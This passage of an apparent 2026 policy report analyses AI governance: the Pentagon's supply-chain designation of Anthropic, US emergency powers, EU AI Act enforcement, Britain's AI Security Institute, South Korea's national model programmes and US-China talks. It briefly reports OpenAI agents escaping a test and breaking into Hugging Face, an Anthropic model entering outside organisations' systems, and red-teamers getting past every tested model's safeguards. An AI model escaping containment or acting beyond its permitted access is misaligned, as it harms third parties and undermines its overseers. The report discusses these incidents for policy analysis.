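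The different wording of the statutes can explain why Anthropic was a supply-chain risk under one and not the other, but not why the judges disagreed about free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin held that it was because Anthropic criticised the Pentagon in public. Lin was also ruling on Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's boycott, where the evidence of punishment is strongest. A department that only wanted a more dependable supplier had no need to forbid its contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

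On 13 October Anthropic asked all the appeals court's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But such rehearings are rare, so three cases are weak evidence for this prediction. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. Unless the court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

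### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government mainly argues that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but can't remove the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. For example, a commander under attack can hardly wait for a company's approval, but Michael told the court that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either restriction.

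Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Many worried more about how the government would treat the next company that disagreed with it than about Claude. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A company could avoid that danger by offering its models without safety limits or by agreeing to limits too vague to enforce.

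The government has the better argument about ordinary purchasing, since it doesn't have to buy a product with conditions it dislikes and no company has a right to a defence contract. But Anthropic has a stronger case than the government against the penalties that went beyond the Pentagon's own systems. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted after the May hearing that an agency could have ended the contract through normal channels, but the Pentagon chose a rarely used security law.

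Human-level AI would make the disagreement more serious. If AI systems replaced many of the people who might refuse an illegal order, a supplier's terms might be one of the few remaining obstacles to carrying it out. But a company that could set those terms for an entire army would have a great deal of power without being elected. Congress could decide by law whether to allow the two disputed uses, and that law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

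### Other powers the government could use

The administration has other ways to put pressure on an AI company. The speeds below are estimates, and don't include lawsuits.

| Power | What it permits | Speed | Main uncertainty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | Ending a contract, choosing another supplier or, after notice, barring a company from federal work | Days to months | How quickly an agency can replace a model it depends on |
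| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first, directing scarce supplies, demanding information | Days to weeks | Whether it can override terms of use or make a company retrain a model |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Same day, after the president declares an emergency | Whether weights count as exempt "information" |
| Nationalisation | Taking ownership or control of a company | Months to years, normally with a new law | Whether the staff would stay |

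Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and must periodically renew most of the act's powers. Under the act, a company must fill the government's priority orders before serving other customers. The usual rules let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't provide the requested service. Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions are regular terms, and that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. The Commerce Department can override these exceptions, but it is unclear whether the courts would allow that here.

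The strength of the government's legal case would depend on what it demanded. An order to give the Pentagon the existing model ahead of other customers would be close to what Congress intended. An order to supply Claude without contractual limits would be harder to justify. An order to retrain Claude to remove its refusals would require the company to make a new product, and it might violate free speech if judges regard decisions about how a model behaves as a form of expression. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth's threats were hard to reconcile, since using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

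The act's power to demand information may be more useful. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but Trump later cancelled the order. The power could let officials learn early about models that companies use only internally, without a new law from Congress. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, but its executives could also go to prison for up to a year.

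A 1977 law gives the president emergency economic powers to act against an unusual threat that originates largely abroad. These powers are better suited to cutting off a foreign customer than to making an American company work for the Pentagon. The law also exempts information and informational materials, an exemption that helped persuade federal judges to block Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2020. A company would probably claim the same exemption for model weights, which are files of numbers.

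Outright nationalisation would be the slowest option. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress could pass a law to take over an AI company, but the government would have to pay its owners fair compensation, perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress can also give a president the authority before it is needed, as it did in 1916. President Wilson used that law the following year to take control of the railways. A similar law for AI would save time if human-level AI came early, but it would also give presidents a dangerous power that they could misuse.

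Belfield proposed a more limited approach in 2024. Regulators would examine independent tests of a risky model before release, and could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. Companies that refused oversight would lose the right to build up large numbers of advanced chips. The government's deal with Anthropic over Fable had a similar outcome, but there was no published standard for other companies to follow.

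### The cost to competitiveness

Anthropic estimated that if all the February and March measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. The government offered no evidence against this estimate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the Pentagon. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

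The designation also hurts the Pentagon by leaving it with fewer suppliers to choose from. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos.

The export order didn't last as long but affected more people. While Fable was offline, paying customers had to go elsewhere, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* points out. Allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, which an ordinary pre-release review would not do.

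The longer-term damage may be to trust in American suppliers. A foreign hospital or bank now knows that Washington can cut off its access to an American model overnight without giving a reason, whereas no one can recall a Chinese open-weight model it has already downloaded. In an 18 June letter, House members asked the Commerce Department about the effect on American competitiveness (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). There is little evidence yet that foreign customers have left for this reason, and access returned before most of them could have changed suppliers.

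### Will companies still share information?

Fear of punishment can also discourage companies from telling officials about dangerous abilities and failed safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a temporary ban would cost a developer 100, and it expects a 30% chance of one if it reports a new jailbreak. Reporting then has an expected cost of 30. If the developer says nothing, there is a 10% chance that officials find out and impose penalties worth 150, an expected cost of 15. The government could make reporting the cheaper choice by more than doubling either the chance of detection or the penalty, or by cutting the chance of a ban to less than 15% for companies that report promptly and repair the fault.

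Anthropic's behaviour gives some reassurance. It briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before giving outsiders access in April, weeks after the designation, and told the government first about the weaknesses in cryptography that it announced in December. The government also argued in California that Anthropic "continues to speak freely" and had become more valuable. Lin replied that her injunction had protected the company since March. A smaller company might lack the money to sue or the public support to risk a quarrel with the president.

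Contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. These predictions come from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and they are hard to check because a company that hides a problem leaves no public record of its decision.

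Clearer rules would reduce the fear while still letting the government act. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government discloses the restriction and the company can challenge it in court. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A law could let officials stop a model immediately and require them to give the company their reasons within days. Officials could show the details of a jailbreak to a judge while keeping them secret from the public.

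## The European Union, Britain and South Korea

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two new models. Users in Europe, Britain and South Korea lost access overnight, and their governments could do nothing about it. The companies with the most capable models are American, and their closest rivals are Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. The EU tries to influence these companies through regulation. Britain tests their models and hopes to be useful enough that they keep giving it access. South Korea is paying its own companies to build alternatives.

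### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2025, developers releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, because such models could do harm on a large scale. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER bill. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building such a model, and assess and reduce its risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.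 They must also test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply.

The Commission couldn't enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. These powers apply wherever a developer has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

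The EU has been less strict about other parts of the act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for models, may also be too small. The think tank Pour Demain found that its planned staff and budget look inadequate, and that it needs at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

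### Escaped agents and the research exemption

The Commission's first major case concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Its first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

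On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that it applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both sides can cite the law, which excludes testing before a model reaches the market but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay in an isolated environment, but its agents attacked a real company. Whether the act applies may also depend on whether the company was already selling the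 same model in Europe. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

If the lawyers are right, the act has a serious gap, because a company would probably use human-level AI internally before selling it. Developers will have a stronger reason to contain their agents if the Commission wins, but they may also run fewer dangerous tests or say less about what goes wrong. Both companies disclosed these incidents themselves, and leniency towards companies that report promptly would encourage such disclosure here too.

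### Does a large market give regulators influence?

The EU's influence over foreign companies depends on what they would lose by ignoring it. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of €50 billion, a fifth of them in the EU, and the Commission orders it to delay a new model by six weeks. Obeying would cost it at most €1.15 billion in European sales. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so the company should obey if it is sure of being fined. If it sees only a 30% chance of the full fine, the expected cost is €450 million and ignoring the order is cheaper. Exclusion from the EU market would be a much stronger deterrent because it would cost the company €10 billion a year in sales.

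So far the evidence mildly favours the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the formal requests, and most of the leading developers signed the code, though Meta refused. Companies can also withhold models from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of Llama, blaming the uncertainty of European rules.

The EU's threat to exclude developers from its market gets weaker as models become more valuable. If American companies had human-level AI and European ones did not, a ban would hurt Europe's economy more than the developer's sales. A developer that used its best model only internally would have no European sales of that model to lose. Market size therefore gives the EU real influence over products like today's chatbots, but much less over the first human-level system.

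### Gigafactories and Europe's lack of compute

The EU also wants more AI companies of its own. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that European models trailed American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. Europe had about 5% of the world's AI compute, against roughly 75% in the United States, and EU start-ups attracted 6% of global venture funding for AI.

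In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The figure includes private investment the Commission hopes to attract. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering sites in 16 countries. By the end of the year the EU had picked 19 smaller "AI factories", mostly attached to public supercomputers, but no site for a gigafactory. The most powerful of those supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

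Five gigafactories would need 500,000 chips, around 8% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. That would be a large addition to Europe's compute. But a big data centre takes one to three years to build, so even a site chosen early in 2026 might not open until 2028 or 2029. The gigafactories would also need customers. European developers pay more for electricity than American ones and lose many of their best people to richer American companies, as Negele and colleagues point out, and public chips don't solve either problem.

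### The case for a European preparedness report

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, which makes it especially hard to adjust if human-level AI arrives early. In a 2025 speech quoted by Negele and colleagues, von der Leyen recalled that when governments negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected that to happen in 2026.

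Negele and colleagues think human-level AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They recommend that von der Leyen commission an official AGI Preparedness Report to address three questions: how Europe can benefit economically while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. The lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing, as well as a small team of experts and the freedom to reach independent conclusions. The team would finish within six months, if possible, and present its work to the heads of government.

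Negele and colleagues argue that another report is worth requesting, even though it may look like a way of avoiding decisions, because Europe could lose a lot by investing too early or by failing to secure access to systems it needs. Several Commission departments run AI programmes, while national governments control defence and intelligence, so a single plan could at least establish who is responsible for what.

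Their model for a preparedness report is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Almost every European leader praised Draghi's report, but a year later the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, found that the EU had fully carried out only about 11% of its recommendations. A preparedness report would cost little and be useful whenever human-level AI arrived, but it would need deadlines and named officials to get more of its recommendations carried out.

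### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, the last £60 million will buy about 7% less than the first. Over the same period, the models will become more capable and harder to test.

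Developers let the institute examine models under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute's researchers measure how well a model can hack or help with dangerous biology, and try to get past the model's safeguards.

In December 2025 the institute reported that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts with laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach", as quoted in the *AI Security Institute* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The laboratory result is more worrying than the test scores, because a lack of practical skill has been one of the main obstacles for amateurs who want to make a biological weapon. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system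 it tested. For biological misuse, this took more than seven hours on one model, compared with ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. Safeguards were therefore improving quickly, at least at some companies, but a patient expert could still get around them.

### Does testing skill earn access?

Supporters of the British approach argue that companies share models with the institute because it is good at finding faults. This is plausible, because the institute offers expert testing that developers would struggle to buy. It has hired researchers from leading laboratories and can draw on the government's secret knowledge of weapons and hacking. In early 2026 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

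Companies may also cooperate to avoid regulation. Ministers promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A company that wants to avoid such a law has a reason to show that voluntary testing works. It is hard to tell this motive apart from respect for the institute's skill. It would help to know how much access the same companies give to less experienced institutes in countries that are not threatening to regulate them.

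The British institute's reliance on companies' consent is a weakness. When the EU's AI Office found the companies' documents insufficient in October, it could demand more and threaten a fine, whereas the British institute could only have asked again. The institute's access may also come to depend on the American government, which hasn't said whether its unpublished framework lets companies share models with foreign governments.

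Britain's skill seems to have brought it earlier and closer contact with new models than a country of its size could otherwise expect, but no right to see them. A company could stop cooperating when the results mattered most, for instance if a test was likely to delay the release of its first human-level system. The EU, by contrast, has strong legal powers but a small staff to use them. Under a regulation published on EUR-Lex, it can bring in independent experts to help evaluate models.

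### British money for companies and compute

In its 2025 spending review, the British government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan. It promised to expand the computing capacity it offers researchers twentyfold, and to provide up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back domestic AI companies, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A new supercomputer in Edinburgh will cost up to £750 million (Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*). The national research funding agency has committed a further £1.6 billion to AI over four years, the government said in *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

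These sums are large for British science but small for the AI industry. The Sovereign AI Unit's whole budget is about what Amazon spends on capital projects in a day. The main public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Twenty times that would be about 109,000 chips, less than a tenth of the capacity SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has. The machines will be valuable to universities and to safety researchers who need to run experiments on large models, but they won't let a British company compete with the leading American laboratories.

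### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government decided that the country needed its own language models, and in June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national "foundation model", which other developers can adapt to many uses. It chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate some at each stage until two remained. Their models were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

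After the first evaluation, in January 2026, the government removed the teams led by Naver, South Korea's biggest internet company, and by the games company NC. The start-up Motif then joined, but the government eliminated it in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage (Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

Motif objected because its model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of AI tests. It scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. That made it tenth in the world and the best model from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the contest's 100 points, while experts' ratings counted for 35 and users'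 ratings for 25. The ministry said Motif did worse on usefulness. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks and could differ by up to 7.4 points in the other two categories combined, so a team could lead on benchmarks and still finish last.

On this index at least, none of the three remaining teams was close to the contest's 95% target. Nine models ranked above Motif's, which scored 47, so the world leader scored higher than that. Upstage's 37 is 79% of Motif's score, which makes it an even smaller share of the leader's. The ministry says the gap has narrowed since the first stage.

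Part of the reason is the size of the support. *120 billion won in GPU support for three 'national AI' teams* (Ahn, 2026) reports that each remaining team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026, worth around 40 billion won ($30 million) in rent. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 slower chips, and its successors have used far more.

### A larger bet

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April persuaded the South Korean government that the contest was too small. It is now planning a separate frontier AI project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. It would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). That is about $290,000 a chip, so the price presumably includes servers, networking and other equipment.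 The government will take shares in return for its money, and companies must invest at least as much as it does.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, has dropped the 95% target. He called matching the richest American companies unrealistic but thought Korea could come close to China's best open models, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Government to seek bids for 4.7 trillion won 'frontier AI' in December*. The chips make this goal believable. Even if each one did the work of ten H100s, the cluster would equal 100,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's data centre at Horinger and about 9% of Colossus 2.

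South Korea's parliament approved the 2027 budget on 2 December, with 9.4 trillion won for AI, about 85% more than in 2026. *Government pours 9.4 trillion won into AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that this includes 4.6 trillion won for developing a top-tier model. The government planned to invite bids that month and choose companies in February, about when the older contest ends. One of the contest's judges complained that starting a new programme before finishing the old one would confuse everybody.

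The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha worries that a single company with 16 trillion won of public and private money would have a monopoly. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that officials first planned to give the work to the contest's two winners, but switched to an open call and shareholdings to avoid favouritism (Seo (2026), in *Bae Kyung-hoon: frontier AI not a presidential order*). He hasn't decided whether to create a new company. Another lawmaker, Han Dong-hoon, rejected the government's explanation that the world had changed, noting that American and Chinese models were already improving quickly when the government designed the contest. Han is right about that, but the government did revise its plan after about 16 months, whereas Japan kept its Fifth Generation programme on one technical path for a decade.

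South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to manage the risks of systems used in areas such as medicine and lending. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce its risks throughout its life. The highest fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), which is too little to influence a large foreign company, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. In November the government said it would revise the act to give more support to innovation, ZDNet Korea reported.

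### Is a national model worth paying for if it trails?

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose a frontier model over the national one once Korea has both, and asks why the contest should continue (Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The same question applies to the frontier project, because Korean customers can already buy better American models. Bae answers that industry often needs a model that meets its cost, speed and security requirements, which need not be the largest model.

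A national model is also insurance against losing access to foreign ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best foreign models are worth 50 trillion won a year to Korea and that a national model would preserve half of this value during a cut-off. The government's 4.7 trillion won would pay for itself if the chance of losing access for a year was above 19%. But Korean companies could download an open-weight model, which might preserve 40% of the value. The national model would then add only 5 trillion won, so the chance of losing access would have to be above 94%.

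The value of a national model therefore depends heavily on whether other countries keep publishing theirs. China's commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced Chinese models with their developers, and if it imposed them, the case for Korea's project would look much stronger. Korea also has good reason not to trust a foreign model in its armed forces or power stations, since testers can't rule out a backdoor. A model behind the frontier is often good enough for such work, which favours the older, cheaper contest. Half a year of chips for that contest cost less than 3% of what the government wants to invest in the frontier project.

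Some of the benefits don't depend on rank. The contest has trained engineers, and the government is using Korean models in a free public AI service. It has budgeted 250 billion won for the service in 2027, enough for about ten million users a day, according to *Science ministry puts 9.4 trillion won into AI next year* (Seo, 2026). Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, warns that the state could crowd out private firms if it builds its own chatbots. He thinks it should buy AI services from Korean companies instead, because a start-up with a government customer can win other customers more easily.

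On the whole, a model that trails the best ones is worth a modest amount of public money for security, skills and sensitive uses. Korea's frontier project is harder to justify on those grounds. The case for it depends on Korean companies turning the model into products that people would buy even with better ones available.

### If human-level AI came early

Suppose an American company announced human-level AI tomorrow. The table gives rough estimates of what each government could do.

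| Government | Within weeks | Within a year | Probably later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Demand information, restrict sales of a released model | Write a preparedness plan, narrow the research exemption | Open several gigafactories |
| Britain | Test models if companies agree, pass an emergency law | Hire more testers, expand the institute | Finish its twentyfold compute expansion |
| South Korea | Move public chips to the best available open model | Install much of its 10,000-chip cluster | Match the leading American models |

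The EU can change its law faster than its reputation suggests. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the package that delayed the high-risk rules, and it took effect within about nine months. But a preparedness report would take half of the first year, which is a good reason to start it now.

Europe could also threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines that only ASML makes, whose export the Dutch government controls. Stopping sales would have little effect for a year or more because chipmakers already have machines in their factories. Stopping maintenance would hurt sooner, but it would also reduce the supply of chips that Europe needs, and ASML relies on American parts. Negele and colleagues conclude that such measures would give Europe limited influence in practice.

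Britain's Parliament can act quickly. In March 2020 it passed the Coronavirus Act six days after ministers introduced it. A similar emergency law could require Google DeepMind's London staff to give officials information and access, but it couldn't compel access to a data centre in Texas. The institute's testers would be more useful to Britain if the American government wanted their help. It might, since few other people have tested as many advanced models. Ministers could try to agree on this with the American government in advance, as the organisers of Canada's workshop advise governments outside the race to do.

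South Korea may have more bargaining power than the EU or Britain, because of its memory chips rather than its national models. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory in the world's AI chips. If they stopped deliveries, Nvidia's production would fall within months. The government would be foolish to order this except in desperation, because chips are the country's largest export, its factories need American equipment and it depends on American troops for its defence. But the government could offer long-term supplies of memory in exchange for a guarantee that Korea won't lose access to American models. It would get better terms before human-level AI arrives, while American companies still need every chip they can get and have less to offer in return.

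## Talks and deterrence between the United States and China

The United States and China could agree on how fast to build AI and how to use it, while Europe, Britain and South Korea are mostly bargaining for access to AI that others build. President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

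### What the two governments wrote and what officials said

In Beijing, the two leaders discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS took this as a sign that AI diplomacy had better prospects. Before the September summit, Trump lowered expectations by saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

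Two days later both governments published texts saying they had agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The Chinese text calls the technology AI, although the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two armed forces also planned to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

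In Shenzhen, officials said more about AI than they put in writing. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the guardrails as "minimum" rather than "joint". China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails or military AI, or say whether the new dialogue had met. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

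The claim about military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

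| Commitment | Who recorded it |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue, with an exchange by or in November | Both governments, in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| AI always under human control | China, in writing, as Xi's view |
| "Guardrails" | Trump, in remarks |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview |

Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would include a ship's defences against an incoming missile, where there may be only seconds to fire. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would not include those defences. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A firmer precedent dates from November 2024,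 when President Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

The incident channel may be the most useful result of the year. If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would have to guess whether American spies had sent them. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise struggled most with this kind of uncertainty. A message from the US government within hours might prevent retaliation if the company had reported the escape and Chinese officials believed the message.

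But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials could reduce both problems within months by agreeing on a list of incidents to report, naming duty officers and testing the line regularly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs in September but cited analysts who thought such working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

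### Wider agreements without the two rivals

Other governments have tried to bring in more countries. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

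The promise to share alerts has some value because OpenAI and Anthropic both had models break out of tests this year. The signatories can do little to slow development, since a company that slowed down would fall behind Google and Meta as well as Chinese developers.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Four days earlier Trump had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Guterres may get a framework by November 2027, but it will probably be weak or lack American support. Drafting it could still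 save time later if an accident led the American government to change its position.

### Why both may race when both prefer restraint

The table below describes a race like the one Abraham and colleagues modelled, with numbers invented for this report. Each cell shows the result for the United States first and China second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
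| **United States races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

The United States gets a higher payoff from racing whether China races (3 rather than 1) or not (8 rather than 6), and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if neither raced.

Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation early enough for the other country to join the race. A country that cheats undetected gets 8. If it is caught, both countries race and each gets 3. On average, cheating is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, or 8 − 5*q*. Keeping the agreement is worth 6, which is more than cheating if *q* is above 40%, so the agreement is worth keeping even if inspectors miss half of all violations.

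They can't make anyone trust it, though. If *q* is 80%, a country that holds back while its rival cheats can expect 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. That is less than the 3 it would get by racing from the start, so a government sure that its rival will cheat will race anyway.

Fear of losing control can have a stronger effect. Suppose there are no inspectors, but each country that races adds a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by *k* on average. Racing alone is then worth 8 − *k*, compared with 6 for holding back. If the rival is already racing, joining in is worth 3 − 2*k* and holding back is worth 1 − *k*. Once *k* is above 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does, and neither country needs a treaty. If a loss of control would lower each country's payoff by 100, *k* passes 2 when each racer adds more than a 2% chance of it. In the earlier example based on Abraham and colleagues,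 a second racer added no danger, so a country that expected its rival to hurry had no reason to wait.

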